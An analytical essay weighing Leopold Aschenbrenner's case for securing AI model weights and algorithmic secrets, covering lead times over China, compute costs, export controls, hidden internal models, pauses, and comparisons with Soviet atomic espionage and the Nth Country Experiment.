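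The claim about speed is true only of a small group of companies. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to eight months, but following the leaders has become far more expensive. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A criminal gang can't afford that, so it has to steal a model or wait for an open-weight one.

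It is harder to tell whether the companies that do follow would have caught up without help. Most of them could read the leader's papers, use its products or hire its former staff, which may have shortened their lags. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post on Anthropic's training delay thinks, without giving figures, that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder. If the commenter is right, past lags understate how long rivals would take alone.

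Whether a few months matter depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of the work. At 1.2 times the speed, a lab with a six-month lead would complete 7.2 months' worth of research before a rival had an equal model, compared with six months' worth without the speedup. If the model tripled the lab's speed, the lab would complete 18 months' worth. The argument against security is therefore reasonable while models help researchers a little, but becomes much weaker once models do most of the research.

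Aschenbrenner also values a lead because it gives the leader time to be careful. He argues that a lab with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months on safety research at the most dangerous stage, but a lab with a lead of only one or two months couldn't. Mahmood put America's lead over China at about seven months, so an extra six months of safety research would leave a lead of about one month.

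### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting methods

Aschenbrenner thinks labs should protect their algorithmic secrets even more urgently than their weights. His argument has four premises:

1. Better methods contribute about as much to AI progress as more computing power does.
2. The leading labs have stopped publishing their methods, so labs that keep them secret can get far ahead.
3. Security is so poor that China can easily take them.
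4. Labs could protect them, because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

In 2024 he thought China would gain little from GPT-4's weights without the recipe. He expected weights to become critical once a model could do AI research, and he wanted labs to start working on protecting them too, because the defences would take years to build.

How much the secrets are worth depends on the length of the lead. Aschenbrenner assumes that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. A rival that acquires t years' worth of methods can then work as if it had

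10^(0.5 × t)

times as many chips. Two years' worth is equivalent to ten times the chips, and four years' worth to a hundred times. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead and put the value of their secrets at 10 to 100 times a rival's computing power. If the lead in methods is only seven months, they are worth about twice the chips. That would still be a large gain, and leaks may be one reason the lead isn't longer.

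His prediction about how the secrets would spread has been less accurate. He expected labs to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and named reinforcement learning as one likely source of them. DeepSeek released R1 seven months later. But it had published the learning algorithm it used for R1 before his essay appeared, and o1's release probably showed it that longer reasoning was worth the extra compute, so better security at OpenAI would have done little to stop it.

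This is a problem for his claim that labs can protect their methods. He points to trading firms that keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. But a trading firm doesn't have to sell anything that reveals its strategy, whereas an AI lab sells its model's outputs. Secrecy works better for details that those outputs don't reveal, such as the data mix or the settings that keep a large training run stable.

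### Methods and chips

Evidence from December 2026 supports Aschenbrenner on the importance of methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. For comparison, 10^26 operations is only two and a half times what Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024.

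Much of the improvement in AI models comes after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The scores come from tests with different settings, and some of the gain may reflect more computing power for reinforcement learning. Still, a rival that only pretrained a larger model would have missed these improvements.

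The cost of one training run also shows why a rival might want the recipe. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Much of the rest presumably goes to serving customers, but experiments also take a large share. A rival that already knew which experiments would succeed could skip many of them.

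Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, calls computing power an important foundation of AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Access to chips may also determine how useful a stolen method is. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help more in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a method saves almost nothing in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A thief with few chips would gain little from such a method, and might even conclude from small tests that it didn't work.

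Export controls and secrecy therefore reinforce each other. If a rival has a third of the leader's chips and its methods are half as efficient, its effective computing power is

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

of the leader's. Stealing the methods raises that to a third, and getting equal chips raises it to a half. Aschenbrenner complained that the United States accepted large costs to make chips perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs while letting secrets of similar value leak. The government has since moved away from the policy he expected: Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that it has loosened export controls. Amodei wants to hold the line on them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he backs three bills aimed at restraining China, called MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

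Chip restrictions may stop working sooner than their supporters hope. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. Both could be right, because the computing power needed to match a given model falls as methods improve.

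### What a lockdown would cost

Strict security slows research. Aschenbrenner considers a slowdown of 10 percent and argues that a country is better off doing research at 90 percent speed and keeping the advantage than going at full speed and having everything stolen at once. Few thefts would be that complete, so a better test is whether the measures delay foreign rivals by more than they delay the lab. A 10 percent slowdown delays the lab by 1.2 months a year. If the measures prevent leaks that would save foreign rivals three months, the country gains. But a lab that adopts the measures alone falls 1.2 months a year behind American competitors that don't, which is one reason Aschenbrenner wants the government involved.

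Secrecy can also keep out the people who would notice that something is wrong. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to work in sealed government-style facilities, under constant monitoring, with each group knowing only what it needs. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, so they can examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished models. A lab could vet a few evaluators as strictly as its own staff, but each would be another person who could leak secrets. Independent researchers, who have found many faults in released models, would still have no access to the lab's internal work.

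### Keeping a capability quiet

Greenblatt's report on o1 is the best recent evidence for hiding a capability altogether. If the report is accurate, competitors made little effort to match OpenAI's unreleased results and moved quickly once they could use the model. Hiding a capability also makes sense only if the lab can keep the secret and gains more from the longer lead than it loses by staying silent.

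Labs already keep some models to themselves. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Claude models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best Claude on sale. A lab can use such a model for its own research while selling older ones. It can't do this indefinitely, because customers will leave if a competitor's public model is better, and a lab that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on infrastructure needs their revenue.

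Rumours limit how long silence can protect a result. News of Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof reached OpenAI before the two had published anything. A vague rumour may still help a rival less than a release does, since rumours about Q* did not prompt anyone to match o1.

A hidden capability also leaves governments and the public unprepared. If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos, the organisations in Project Glasswing could not have used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes that the companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power.

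Publishing such measurements is a compromise between silence and release. Kaplan shared Anthropic's loss record after Jakub Pachocki had shared OpenAI's and proposed that labs use loss to set common limits. Outsiders can now see that both companies have better models than they sell, but they would have missed the improvement in the three Sonnet models from loss alone. According to IT之家, McCandlish said on X that disclosing Anthropic's use of computing power hurts the company competitively, but that he considers it worthwhile. Rivals can learn from a falling loss curve that further progress is possible, as they could from OpenAI's graphs for o1, but not how to achieve it.

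### Misjudged rivals and the value of a pause

A lab decides how fast to move partly by guessing how close its rivals are, and secrecy makes the guess less reliable. Greenblatt's source said OpenAI's staff thought other companies had made advances similar to o1's when those companies were actually well behind. A lab that wants three months to test a new model may cut the testing short if it thinks a competitor will release an equal one in a month. If the competitor actually needs ten months, the lab has taken an unnecessary risk by testing less.

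A leading lab's success can also speed up its rivals. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", though he argues that a leader can also persuade competitors to adopt safer practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that a company in second place can also set a good example. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that treating AI as a matter of national defence makes the dangerous race Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

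A lab that slows down on its own achieves little when rivals are close. If the leading lab stops and the second lab is a month behind, the second lab reaches the same level a month later, however long the leader waits. But if the second lab depends on the leader for ideas or outputs to copy, the leader's pause slows both labs.

In November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). It compared the delay with Amodei's proposed waiting periods, during which a lab could not use a new model to improve later ones. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, had earlier estimated the effect of limiting the computing power that labs spend on making models more capable:

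| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | 2 weeks before AI can fully automate AI research |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months before AI can fully automate AI research |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster |

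The first estimate is small mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suspects that it overstates the delay, because Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The longer estimates depend on labs following the rules consistently. All of these figures come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed.

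Amodei believes that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risks. Lifland thinks the world needs many years, far more than America's lead over China, and therefore needs an international agreement. On either view, a country can safely slow down alone only while it is ahead, so a theft that erased its lead would also take away the extra time for safety research.

### The atomic bomb as a comparison

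Aschenbrenner supports his case with the history of nuclear secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements suggesting that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Early the next year, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work. The German project turned to heavy water, and Aschenbrenner believes this mistake doomed it.

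Silence helped delay Germany's bomb project, but other things also held it back. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes German researchers as divided and suggests that their leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, may not have been eager to build a weapon. He cites an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on the project. Szilard and his colleagues had feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but it was a much weaker rival than the Allies believed.

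Spies in Britain and America saved the Soviet Union time in building an atomic bomb, though nobody can say exactly how much. The best known was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb. In November 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Gordon Dean, said that Fuchs had brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. The Federation of American Scientists cited "some estimates" that all the spies together saved about two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

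The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. On these estimates, it would have needed four and a half to six years without espionage. That agrees with the CIA's 1946 forecast, which, according to History Today, was for a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953.

Stolen information did little for the Soviet atomic bomb project until the country's leadership acted on it. In October 1941 a spy sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was possible. The German army was advancing on the city, Stalin's security chief suspected a trick, and the leadership did not act on the report. In May 1945 the project's leaders were still asking for only about 400 more people for their main laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in some way. As with o1, a public demonstration prompted a rival to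 act after private information had failed to.

Soviet physicists could also have worked out much of the science themselves. Holloway says two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated by 1941 that about 10 kilograms of material would be enough for a bomb. They relied on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, who later recalled wondering whether he should publish it. According to History Today, Soviet scientists acknowledged that the spies' information had helped them avoid false trails, but said it left them many questions to answer.

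The US government tested how far a country could get toward a nuclear bomb without spies. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory began the test, called the Nth Country Experiment, in 1964 (National Security Archive, 2025). It asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from public sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory kept them away from classified information and answered their questions only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give anything away.

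They completed a plutonium bomb design after about three years of part-time work. A weapons designer told Dobson and Selden that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Nuclear Museum notes that two experts found disagreements with the laboratory's own calculations, though censors have removed most of the details. The three men had access to computers and were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They believed that a large published literature and the knowledge that a bomb could work gave them an advantage over the scientists of the 1940s.

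The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a bomb but never had to build one. The laboratory estimated that the reactor and processing plants for the plutonium would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. Obtaining material was also a problem for the Soviet project. According to Holloway, the project's head thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first reactor, about as much time as some estimates credit to Fuchs's spying.

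The comparison with nuclear weapons therefore fits algorithmic secrets better than weights. A training method, like a bomb design, is of little use without scarce materials and skilled people. Stolen weights are the finished product, and a thief can copy them at almost no cost. Running the model still takes chips, but unlike plutonium, chips can be rented by the hour.

The time saved could also matter more in AI than it did for nuclear weapons. *Catching Fuchs* treats six months to two years as insignificant beside the decades of nuclear confrontation that followed. But America's whole lead over China in AI is shorter than two years, and a stolen model, unlike a bomb, could help its new owner build a better one.
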